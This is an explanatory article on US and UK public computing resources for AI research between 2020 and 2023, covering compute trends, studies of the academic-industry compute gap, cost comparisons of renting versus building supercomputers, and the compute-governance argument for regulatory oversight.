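# Public computing for AI research and its relation to compute governance, 2020–2023: the US National AI Research Resource and the UK Future of Compute Review

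## Why AI computing power became scarce outside industry, and two policy responses

Public compute is computing power that a government pays for and gives to chosen users, usually academic researchers and small firms, either as time on a machine or as credit with a commercial cloud service. Between 2020 and 2023, the United States and the United Kingdom each planned a national supply of computing power for artificial intelligence. The American plan became the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), and the British plan became the AI Research Resource (AIRR). Both plans were a response to the fact that training a leading AI model had come to need more computing power than almost anyone outside a few large companies could afford. In the same years, a group of researchers, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, argued that the concentration of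 computing power in a few companies gave governments a practical way to oversee advanced AI. This approach is called compute governance.

### What compute is and how to count it

"Compute" means the computing power used to train or run AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, all of which require skilled people. Compute comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to render images. Large jobs run on thousands of these chips connected in a data centre.

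The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A training run is measured by its total FLOP, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). People who share a machine usually measure their use in time. A GPU-hour is one hour of one chip, and a node-hour is one hour of one server, which often holds eight chips.

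To get from chip time to FLOP one needs the chip's top speed and its utilisation, meaning the share of that speed a program achieves in practice (chips spend part of their time waiting for data). Take a chip with a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, roughly that of NVIDIA's A100, a standard data-centre chip of the early 2020s, and assume 40% utilisation. Then:

1 GPU-hour = 3,600 seconds × 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

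A node-hour on an eight-chip server provides about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The largest models of early 2022 took around 8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, going by the trend line in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022). Training one would take nearly 1.9 million GPU-hours, which is about eleven weeks on a thousand such chips, while a university department with a single eight-chip server would need 26 years. Both times would double at half the utilisation.

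All of this concerns training, in which a program works through a very large dataset and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model on new input is called inference. One training run takes far more compute than one chatbot answer, but there are so many answers that inference uses most AI compute overall. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates of inference's share from Amazon's cloud business (90%) and NVIDIA (80 to 90%).

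Researchers may also be unable to afford inference, even with a model they can download for free. *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022), GovAI's evidence to a British government review, gives the example of BLOOM, an open-source language model with 176 billion weights. BLOOM needs more than 350 gigabytes of memory to run, and a server big enough to hold it cost over $199,000 at its release.

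### How fast the requirement grew

Sevilla and colleagues estimated the compute used to train 123 milestone machine-learning systems. Until about 2010 the amount doubled roughly every 21 months, close to the pace at which chips improved. After that it doubled about every six months. They also found a separate group of very large models, trained by large corporations from late 2015 onwards and beginning with the Go-playing program AlphaGo. These models used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems of the time. Compute within this group doubled more slowly, about every ten months, but that figure rests on fewer than twenty models, and the researchers admit that they sorted models into the group by intuition first and justified the choice afterwards. The exact pace depends a good deal on which models are counted. An earlier OpenAI analysis of 15 systems had found a doubling time of only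 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018.

Training compute grew much faster than computing became cheaper, which made it hard for universities to keep up. Heim and Anderljung estimated that training compute grew by a factor of 55 million over twelve years, while the computing power a dollar of GPU bought doubled only every two and a half years. Cheaper chips would account for a factor of about 28. The remaining factor of roughly two million had to come from spending on more chips and running them for longer. Google's language model PaLM trained for more than 64 days on thousands of chips, which would have cost between $9 million and $23 million in cloud computing. Few academic grants are that large. Heim and Anderljung noted that every system to set a new record for training compute since 2016 had come from a private laboratory. Money was not always enough, since even companies with budgets in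 the billions waited months or years for large chip orders, according to Sastry and colleagues.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database kept by a research group that tracks AI trends, showed that the computing power used to train notable models was still doubling every six months in September 2025. The supply of hardware has grown more slowly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

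### Concentration as a gap to close

Advocates of public compute read these figures as evidence of a "compute divide" between large AI companies and everyone else. Their simplest complaint is that researchers without a large cluster cannot run some experiments. Companies usually solve this by renting computing power, as most AI developers do, mainly from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. But by early 2024, most major developers of large models either belonged to one of those three companies or had a compute partnership with one, according to Sastry and colleagues, while universities had neither.

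A second complaint is that the disparity in computing power has contributed to many computer science professors moving to industry, full-time or part-time, which leaves fewer to train doctoral students and reduces research on questions with no commercial value. The disparity seems to be only one reason for these moves, since companies also pay much better, and public compute would not change that.

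Heim and Anderljung were "particularly worried" that outside experts would be unable to examine the most important models. These experts would need to test whether the models stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions and treat people fairly, and to study what inside them produces a given behaviour. If only the developer can afford to run such tests, nobody else can check its claims.

These complaints call for different amounts of hardware. Letting academics train frontier models means matching the spending of the largest companies, and matching it again a year later. Examining a finished model is much cheaper. Sastry and colleagues suggest that running one copy of a frontier model may take only a few dozen chips. A fairly modest national facility could therefore do a lot to help outside researchers examine models, provided that companies give them access, but very little to help academics keep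 up with companies in training them.

A government that accepts the case for public compute still has to decide how to supply it. Credits with existing cloud companies are quick to hand out because they need no new institution, but they send public money to the firms whose dominance was part of the complaint.

### Concentration as a means of oversight

Compute governance begins from the same facts. Heim and Anderljung set out its core argument in August 2022, and Sastry and colleagues published the fullest statement of it in February 2024. A model's performance tends to rise with the compute used to train it, and a more capable model can do more good and more harm. Regulators can therefore use training compute as a rough sign of how much care a model needs, and they can know the figure before the model is tested or even finished.

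The evidence for the first step comes from scaling laws. As developers increase compute, data and model size, a model's average error at predicting the next word in a text falls smoothly, following a power law. Developers can use this curve to forecast average error well, but they can forecast particular skills less reliably, because these may appear suddenly.

The link between compute and capability also shifts over time, because better algorithms get more out of each operation. Sastry and colleagues accepted that any fixed threshold would need revision for this reason. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models his company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the threshold for the US government's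 2023 reporting requirement. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN, a user of the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. That seems right, at least for agreements that rely on a fixed threshold.

Regulators in most industries look at the product, but Sastry and colleagues argue that this is difficult for AI because a trained model is a file. Someone can steal it or publish it, a single copy runs on relatively little hardware, and no regulator could hope to find every copy. Training, however, needs a large number of chips at once, and the paper argues that four properties make those chips easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent.

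Clusters for frontier training are detectable because they hold tens of thousands of chips. One with 20,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and needs a building, permits, a power supply and up to several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of only about 140 data centres worldwide above 100 megawatts in 2023. Clusters have also been getting bigger, which makes them harder to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) records that systems of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, while xAI's Colossus had 200,000 in 2024. Finding the building is easier than learning what it is used for, because a satellite image does not show whether the machines inside are training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. A regulator needs the owner's records to find out, which raises privacy questions.

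Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip busy with one job also cannot do another. Published data and algorithms have neither feature, since anyone who has downloaded a paper can pass it on. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is **quantifiable** in a way that a research team's talent is not. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and connections. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP also puts a ceiling on what a cluster can do. At the same 40% utilisation, 20,000 A100 chips training for ninety days yield about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

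A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, uses them to make the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU design. Newcomers cannot catch up quickly because the lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues warn that this concentration could change, and it has begun to change in chip design. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it supplies to Google, at the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

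Ownership of AI hardware is less concentrated than its manufacture, and less concentrated by company than by country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together still use under half of the world's total. A regulator who watched only those developers would miss most of the hardware, which is an argument for dealing with the cloud companies that rent it out.

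Researchers considered several ways to regulate AI through compute. The mildest is for developers or cloud providers to report very large training runs to the government. Know Your Customer (KYC) rules, a term from banking, would require cloud providers to identify customers who buy large amounts of compute. These rules would also close a gap in export controls, since a foreign buyer who cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one over the internet. Licensing, the strictest option, would require developers to get permission before using large amounts of compute, or before using it for certain purposes. Critics objected that licences would keep out new competitors, centralise power and tempt the biggest companies to capture the regulator. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry of AI chips. They present all of these as illustrations and say they disagree among themselves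 about which would be desirable.

They add that such rules should exempt small-scale computing, which would include most university work. They also count subsidised access for academics as a use of compute governance, because it changes who can build what.

### The sequence of events, 2020–2023

The two responses developed side by side, sometimes in the same documents.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
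| March 2020 | John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University call for a US National Research Cloud. |
| January 2021 | The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 becomes law and provides for a task force to plan the NAIRR. |
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues publish their estimates of training compute. |
| June 2022 | GovAI recommends to the US task force that larger grants of public compute carry stricter review. |
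| August 2022 | Heim and Anderljung make the same recommendation to the UK's Future of Compute Review. |
| 7 October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. |
| January 2023 | The US task force publishes its final plan for the NAIRR. |
| March 2023 | The UK's Future of Compute Review publishes its report. |
| 17 October 2023 | The United States updates its chip restrictions. |
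| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires reports on very large training runs and orders a pilot of the NAIRR. |

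## Studies of the gap between academic and industry computing

When John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li called for a National Research Cloud in March 2020, the evidence for a compute divide was mostly anecdotal, drawn from professors' complaints and newspaper reports of them. No systematic study existed. Over the next few years, several groups counted papers, models and chips, and found that companies were pulling far ahead of academia. Other groups asked AI researchers what held back their own work, and most ranked another constraint above computing power.

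### Who publishes at the leading AI conferences

In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) collected 171,394 papers presented at 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019 and recorded where their authors worked. Ten of the conferences were about AI, and the other 47 covered subjects such as software engineering and mobile computing.

Ahmed and Wahed's dividing line was 2012, when a neural network trained on GPUs won ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. The organiser called the result unexpected. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, soon took over much of AI research and created a need for GPUs. Ahmed and Wahed treated the shift as a natural experiment because universities and companies had not expected it.

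A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because companies might have published more after 2012 anyway. Ahmed and Wahed therefore predicted how many papers each group of institutions would have published at each AI conference if deep learning had never taken off. Their method, generalised synthetic control, builds the prediction from four parts:

predicted papers = the conference's usual level + the general level that year + the conference's response to shared trends + an allowance for the conference's size

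The model estimates the shared trends from the 47 other conferences and uses the years before 2012 to measure how closely each AI conference followed them. It then predicts the number of papers on the assumption that each AI conference would have kept following those trends without deep learning. The effect of deep learning is the actual number of papers minus the predicted number.

| Group | Average papers per conference per year, all 57 conferences | Actual minus predicted at AI conferences since 2012 | The same, with each paper split among its authors |
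|---|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | 23 | +44 | +22 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40 | +18 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | no clear change | −6 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14 | −12 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −6 | −7 |

In the main count, a paper by one author at Google and one at MIT counts as a full paper for both groups. The last column counts each paper once and divides the credit, which roughly halves the gains at the top. Much of the growth was in joint work. Per conference, companies published about 41 more papers with universities than predicted, but only eight more on their own. The prediction accounts for the large growth of AI conferences, so "14 fewer" means that a university group published 14 fewer papers than expected at a conference of that size, not that its output fell.

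Ahmed and Wahed ran several checks. They applied the method to two software engineering conferences, where deep learning should have made little difference, and found no effect. They also found no effect when they reran the analysis as if the breakthrough had come in 2009. The loss for universities ranked 201–300 held when they used a different ranking system, but the loss for those ranked 301–500 did not always hold.

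This is good evidence that the rise of deep learning changed who published, but much weaker evidence that computing power was the reason. Deep learning also raised the value of large private datasets and of the few people who knew how to use them, and big companies could afford the computing, the data and the people. Ahmed and Wahed tried to isolate the effect of compute by relating each group's output of papers to OpenAI's yearly estimate of the compute used to train the best-known models. Company output rose much more steeply with that estimate than output from the top universities did. But the estimate is one number per year, the same for every institution, so anything else that grew over the same period, such as salaries, would fit about as well.

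Ahmed and Wahed also compared the wording of abstracts at one of the AI conferences. Companies and top universities mentioned GPUs more often, while universities ranked 301–500 wrote more about older statistical methods and computational cost. A shortage of computing power could produce this pattern, but a lack of training in deep learning could produce some of it too. Ahmed and Wahed attributed the divergence to compute only "in part", but still concluded that governments might have to provide a national research cloud.

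### Who trains the largest models

Ahmed and Wahed returned to the subject in 2023 with Neil Thompson of MIT in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, published in *Science*. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Industry's share of the ten biggest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

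Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson had less data on compute itself. They used the number of weights in a model as a proxy, and found that industry's image-recognition models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones in 2021. They had more direct evidence of a shortage from Canada's national computing platform for academics, where demand for GPUs had grown 25-fold since 2013 and supply had recently met only a fifth of it. These figures may overstate the shortage, since researchers tend to request more computing when they don't pay for it. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson wanted universities to keep enough capacity to audit companies' models or build alternatives in the public interest, but did not argue that academia should do any particular share of AI research.

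*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), by Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues including Lennart Heim of GovAI, examined the compute used to train about 650 notable models from a database started by Sevilla and colleagues. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, the share produced by academic labs fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one.

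A database of "notable" models could favour companies, whose millions of customers make it easier for a model to become widely used. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore left out models that qualified as notable only because they were widely used. The remaining sample still favours models that set performance records, which tend to be expensive.

The largest academic-led self-supervised model was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but used less than 1% of the compute used for industry's largest model. The public supercomputers that existed before the NAIRR had therefore not closed the gap between the largest academic and industry models, and public systems have since fallen further behind. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the performance of leading industry systems grew 2.7-fold a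 year and that of public-sector systems 1.9-fold. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles about every two years.

The gap appeared smaller in everyday research. In papers at the 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, teams with industry authors reported hardware five times as powerful on average as that of purely academic teams. About 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics, but some of the others had equipment similar to that of academic teams. These figures depend on what teams chose to disclose. Besiroglu and colleagues sampled 519 papers and could work out training compute for only 109 models.

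Besiroglu and colleagues worried most that AI research would receive less outside scrutiny. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced a new model, 81% of the all-academic teams released their code, and the estimated rate for all-industry teams was 32 percentage points lower. If the most compute-intensive work moves into companies, outsiders will probably see less of it. They therefore wanted public compute to go to research that companies neglect, such as safety and interpretability.

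### What researchers say limits them

In the summer of 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked researchers about the gap between academic and industry computing. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, by Micah Musser and colleagues. *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), gave a fuller account of the statistics. CSET planned the study with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which Etchemendy and Li directed, so it was not a project of people opposed to public compute.

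CSET compiled a survey list of 27,172 authors at US institutions who had published in leading AI venues between 2016 and 2021, and added 3,894 people in technical AI jobs in industry. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. About two-thirds of those who completed the survey worked in academia.

CSET asked respondents what had mattered to their most significant project of the previous five years. Ninety per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their current budget doubled, just over half said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy more or better compute. Respondents had turned down or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had not rejected any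 projects for lack of compute in the previous two years.

Most academics in CSET's survey did not see a lack of compute as a major reason to leave for industry, which weakens one of the arguments for public compute.

CSET also found a smaller divide than the counts of models suggest. Academics spent less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but reported about the same number of GPU-hours. This result is somewhat doubtful because chips differ greatly in speed. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, give top speeds of 70 trillion operations a second for the RTX 3090, a desktop card popular in universities, and 310 trillion for the A100. An hour on an A100 can therefore provide more than four times as much compute as an hour on an RTX 3090. Gelles and colleagues acknowledged that academics may have slower chips. They preferred GPU-hours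 to dollars because more respondents could supply the figure, and because many academics use machines their university has already paid for, which makes their spending look low.

Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for compute had grown faster than their access to it. Researchers who used more compute also worried more about having too little, and academics who used the most were the most worried.

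CSET concluded that if heavy users of compute are the most eager to get more, compute offered to everyone may go mainly to them and widen the gap between them and other academics. When asked what the government could usefully provide, respondents chose grants most often (325 people), followed by compute (268) and data (238). Respondents may have preferred grants for their flexibility, since a grant can pay for compute or for a programmer. Still, half or more of the respondents wanted public compute.

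The survey's main weakness is that fewer than one in fifty people on CSET's list responded, and those who did may not be representative. The project's public archive, *Compute Survey 2022*, contains the questionnaire and analysis code, but research-ethics rules prevented CSET from releasing the responses, so outsiders cannot try other ways of weighting them.

### How both findings can hold

The surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. For *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*, Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 researchers in natural language processing in July 2021, and 57% said that a lack of computing resources had kept them from running experiments important to a project in the past year. In CSET's survey, 76% of respondents had also revised a project at least sometimes because they lacked compute. These findings are consistent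 with CSET's because a lack of compute can hinder most researchers while being the biggest obstacle for only a few.

Averages also hide how unevenly GPUs are distributed among researchers. Lee and colleagues found that 62% of those who gave a figure had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people out of 229 had more than a hundred each, and together they held 86% of all the GPUs in the survey. The study found no statistically significant difference between any two job sectors, which appears to agree with CSET, but a few very large outliers can easily make such a test miss a real difference. A count of the largest models covers almost only these outliers, which have little effect on a survey of typical researchers.

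Researchers also adapt to limited compute. One of CSET's respondents wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". A researcher who has done this for years will truthfully report that compute does not limit their current work. Besiroglu and colleagues saw the same adaptation in publications. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, academics could study a large model without paying to train one, and the number of NeurIPS papers on BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Among the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, those whose abstracts mentioned compute more often had a smaller share of papers from purely academic teams.

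The harm from this adaptation is hard to measure. The compute divide does little harm if researchers move to equally valuable topics that need less compute. But if they give up questions that only large experiments can answer, a survey about constraints will understate the loss, because researchers no longer think of the abandoned questions as their projects. CSET's questions about rejected projects capture some of this loss, but they cover only the past two years and only ideas that respondents considered.

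CSET's sample may also have underrepresented researchers at lower-ranked universities. CSET took its academics from leading conferences and journals, so it could not survey anyone who had stopped publishing there before 2016, and Ahmed and Wahed argued that deep learning had crowded researchers at lower-ranked universities out of such conferences. This concern is limited, though, because about a third of the university email domains in the sample belonged to institutions ranked below 200.

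Together, the studies support public compute for a fairly small group with a severe shortage better than they support it as a remedy for AI research in general. Musser (2023) went further in an opinion article for *The Hill*, urging policymakers to serve the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models".

### The gap since 2022

CSET closed its survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and language models soon stopped being an anomaly in AI research. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, searched 34,828 papers accepted at eight AI conferences for work on foundation models, meaning large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Such papers made up 2% of the total in 2022, 10% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. A survey representative of AI research in mid-2022 would therefore have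 been out of date within two years.

Not all foundation-model research needs a supercomputer. About three-quarters of the foundation-model papers had a senior author at a university, and the median accepted paper used four GPUs. Nearly half of the papers dealt with running finished models, and only 13% with pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Pre-training papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest, but GPU use did not differ significantly between academic and industry papers. The mean was 46 GPUs, more than eleven times the median, and companies dominated the range with the most computing power. The pattern that Lee and colleagues found in 2021 persisted even though the subject of research had changed.

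These numbers are rough because only about 17% of the papers gave the number of GPUs used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. Published figures tend to understate what a project needs. Among authors who gave a figure for a paper that also gave one, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper stated, often for experiments that they left out.

Khandelwal and colleagues asked 50 academics in April 2024 what computing hardware they could use for one experiment. The typical answer was four GPUs for a few days. Of the respondents, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The sample was small and recruited through Twitter, Slack and word of mouth, but the paper also tests what such hardware can do. Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights, originally took 64 GPUs three days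 to train. With careful tuning, four A100s could train it in 18 days, using well under half the GPU time. The version with 6.9 billion weights would take 170 days on four A100s.

A modest public facility would probably help most by letting university groups train models from scratch. With a few dozen good GPUs for a month, a group could train models with several billion parameters and change one part of the training setup at a time, which is slow or impossible on the machines most groups have.

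Industry produces nearly all leading AI models. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research*, report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI found none from academia. They also cite survey figures, but these match those of Khandelwal's 50 academics and are not separate evidence. For 2025, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 87 of 95 notable models from industry, five from joint teams and one from academia. Both counts use Epoch AI's database, which grew out of the one used by Besiroglu and colleagues and the *Science* article, so the agreement among all these studies is weaker evidence than it appears. Stanford HAI also warns that the database is a hand-picked selection, though the selection would have to be very unusual to miss a large group of academic models at the frontier.

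Computing power is also unevenly spread among universities. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive group in the United States, made up about 71% of the users of the country's shared academic computing and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Some of this is expected, since those universities do much of the country's research, but it still suggests that CSET was right to worry about who would use public compute if it were offered.

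## The National Research Cloud proposal of 2020 and the criticism it met

In a March 2020 essay for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), *National AI Research Resource*, Etchemendy and Li asked the US government to appoint a task force that would establish a "National Research Cloud". Their main example was Meena, a chatbot that Google had just announced. Google had used nearly $1.5 million worth of computing to train it, more than most companies, let alone university groups, could spend on one research project. Two years later, training PaLM would have cost at least six times as much.

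Etchemendy and Li wanted the cloud to give researchers help from specialists and secure access to large government datasets, as well as computing power. Health records from Medicare and the Veterans Administration, for example, might help improve care and reduce its cost, and government weather data might help forecast crop yields.

Stanford HAI had already persuaded the leaders of 22 universities to sign a joint letter to President Trump and Congress, but held it back while universities dealt with the pandemic. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported on the letter in April. The letter, *National Research Cloud*, did not say who should own the computers. The government could house them in national laboratories, buy time from commercial cloud companies, or combine the two to get started faster.

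### A law that ordered a study

Representative Anna Eshoo and two colleagues introduced the *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020* in the House on 4 June 2020, and Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich sponsored it in the Senate. VentureBeat reported in *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) that more than 20 organisations supported the bill by the end of June. They included Stanford, Ohio State and the non-profit Mozilla, as well as AWS (Amazon's cloud business), Google, IBM and NVIDIA, which could expect to sell chips or cloud services to the new resource. Portman presented the bill as a response to China. In a statement at its introduction, quoted by MeriTalk, he warned against taking the American lead in AI for granted.

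In July the House Armed Services Committee added the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, according to Nextgov's *Congress Inches Closer to Creating a National Cloud for AI Research* (2020). Trump vetoed the defence act in December. The House overrode the veto by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The act became law on 1 January 2021, and its AI provisions are known as the National AI Initiative Act of 2020.

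The U.S. Code (2020) defines the resource as a system that gives "researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" access to compute, datasets prepared for AI, educational tools and user support. The Act told the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office to set up a task force to investigate the "feasibility and advisability" of the resource, but did not create the resource itself. The task force was to have twelve technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations. The same section required it to write a full plan for creating and sustaining the resource, even if it concluded that the resource was a bad idea.

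Congress also changed the June bill in two ways that gave critics more chance to be heard. It doubled the time for the reports, allowing twelve months for an interim report and six more for the final one, and it added civil rights and disability rights organisations to the groups the Task Force had to consult. Creating the resource would take another law, which members of Congress were still proposing in 2025.

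The government announced the Task Force's members, including Li, in June 2021 and then asked for public comments. That October, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (Ho, King and colleagues, 2021) set out a detailed design that HAI had commissioned. The same month, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, opposed the plan in a long joint comment, *Democratize AI?* (2021).

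Ho and colleagues had an interest in the outcome. Stanford had lobbied for the task force, co-author Russell Wald had built the coalition behind the bill, and HAI received money and cloud computing from Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. They disclosed all of this and said that no donor took part in the research. Their main finding on cost was not favorable to the donors.

### What renting and building would cost

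Ho and colleagues thought the government's main decision was whether to rent computing power or build public machines. Commercial clouds already existed, offered a wide range of hardware and ran software that AI researchers knew. A public supercomputer would take about two years to build after a contractor was chosen, and would probably need replacing after about seven years. Nobody had yet shown that a public system on this scale could be as easy to use as a commercial one.

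To compare the costs, Ho and colleagues took Summit, an IBM supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 of NVIDIA's V100 GPUs, and priced the same number of these chips on AWS. Each AWS server held eight, so they assumed 3,456 servers. Over five years, the costs come to roughly:

Summit: $155 million to build + $15 million for engineering + $15 million for maintenance + interest ≈ $192 million

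AWS, in constant use: 7.5 × $192 million ≈ $1.4 billion

AWS, at full use for 42 hours a week: 2.8 × $192 million ≈ $540 million

The AWS prices include a 10% discount that one large university had negotiated. To match Summit's cost under constant use, the government would have needed an 88% discount. These prices imply that renting would be cheaper only if the chips were idle about nine-tenths of the time.

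The Summit figure is too low because it excludes electricity, staff and a building. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed some non-hardware costs. They reported that Oak Ridge's computing facility had requested $225 million for 2021 to operate all its systems. Charging that entire sum to Summit every year would overstate its cost, raising the five-year total to about $1.3 billion and almost removing the advantage of owning. If Summit's share were a third, AWS would cost about two and a half times as much as Summit under constant use and slightly less under part-time use.

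Organisations that run their own machines have made similar comparisons, which Ho and colleagues collected.

| Owned system | Cost of renting as a multiple of owning |
|---|---|
| Purdue University's shared clusters, over five years | 2.7 (AWS), 3.2 (Microsoft), 5.5 (Google) |
| Indiana University's Big Red II, against a three-year AWS reservation | 2.5 |
| Virginia Tech's clusters, over five years | 8.8 (AWS) |
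| Compute Canada, the national platform for Canadian academics | 4 to 10 |

These organisations had a reason to want their own machines to look like good value, but Compute Canada included operating costs as well as purchase costs, and renting still cost more in every case. A national machine would probably stay busy, since demand at Compute Canada far exceeded supply. The evidence therefore favours owning, although the true cost advantage is probably smaller than the factor of 7.5 for Summit.

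Ho and colleagues recommended that the government start by both renting computing and building its own. It would expand CloudBank, an NSF programme through which researchers obtain commercial cloud computing, to give academics quick access. It would also build a public facility as a pilot to learn whether it could offer a comparable service. The results would guide any later move from renting to owning.

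### Whether renting would entrench the largest companies

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society thought the government would never own the computing infrastructure. They argued that for years to come only the largest technology companies could provide enough computing power and the software tools researchers use, so the government would have to rent from them. Public money would then pay to expand the companies' infrastructure, more researchers would depend on it, and the companies would become harder for regulators and the public to restrain.

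The institutes had some evidence from the plan's supporters. Etchemendy had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be "a huge mistake" because the machines would soon be out of date. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal advisory body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had recommended working with companies to avoid the start-up costs of a government data centre. Executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the commission.

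But the claim that only large technology companies could supply the computing was too strong. NITRD's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources* (2020), a report from the federal programme that coordinates computing research, named four public supercomputers that could already serve federally funded AI researchers. Ho and colleagues also disagreed with Etchemendy, since they wanted the government to try building a public supercomputer. They pointed out that private companies would be involved either way, because a public supercomputer also needs chips and contractors from concentrated industries. Buying a machine still creates less dependence than renting one, because the owner decides who may use it and does not face a new price when a cloud contract ends.

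Ho and colleagues answered their critics again in *The Hill*, in an opinion article titled *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?* They replied "We're already there" to people worried about the concentration of power in AI research, and predicted that the concentration would get worse without a research cloud. This was a poor answer to the institutes, which agreed that power was concentrated and wanted to know why the government should pay the companies that held it.

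Ho and colleagues' better answer was that the government would rent only until it had public machines, but they set no date for that change and no test that would trigger it. Familiar software makes it convenient for researchers to start on a commercial cloud and also gives them a reason to stay. The institutes had already identified this software as a source of the companies' power, so the plan did not resolve the institutes' main worry.

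The money alone would not have entrenched the companies much, because the institutes spoke of hundreds of millions of dollars, while Ho and colleagues cited a figure of $80 billion for what five large technology companies had spent on research and development in 2018. The effect on academics is more worrying. Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* reports that Meredith Whittaker, who signed the joint comment for AI Now, compared the companies' relationship with academic AI to the US military's influence over scientific research. A professor who relies on a company for computing may hesitate to criticise it. Government credits could reduce this pressure even if the money went to the same company, because the company would no longer choose which professors received them.

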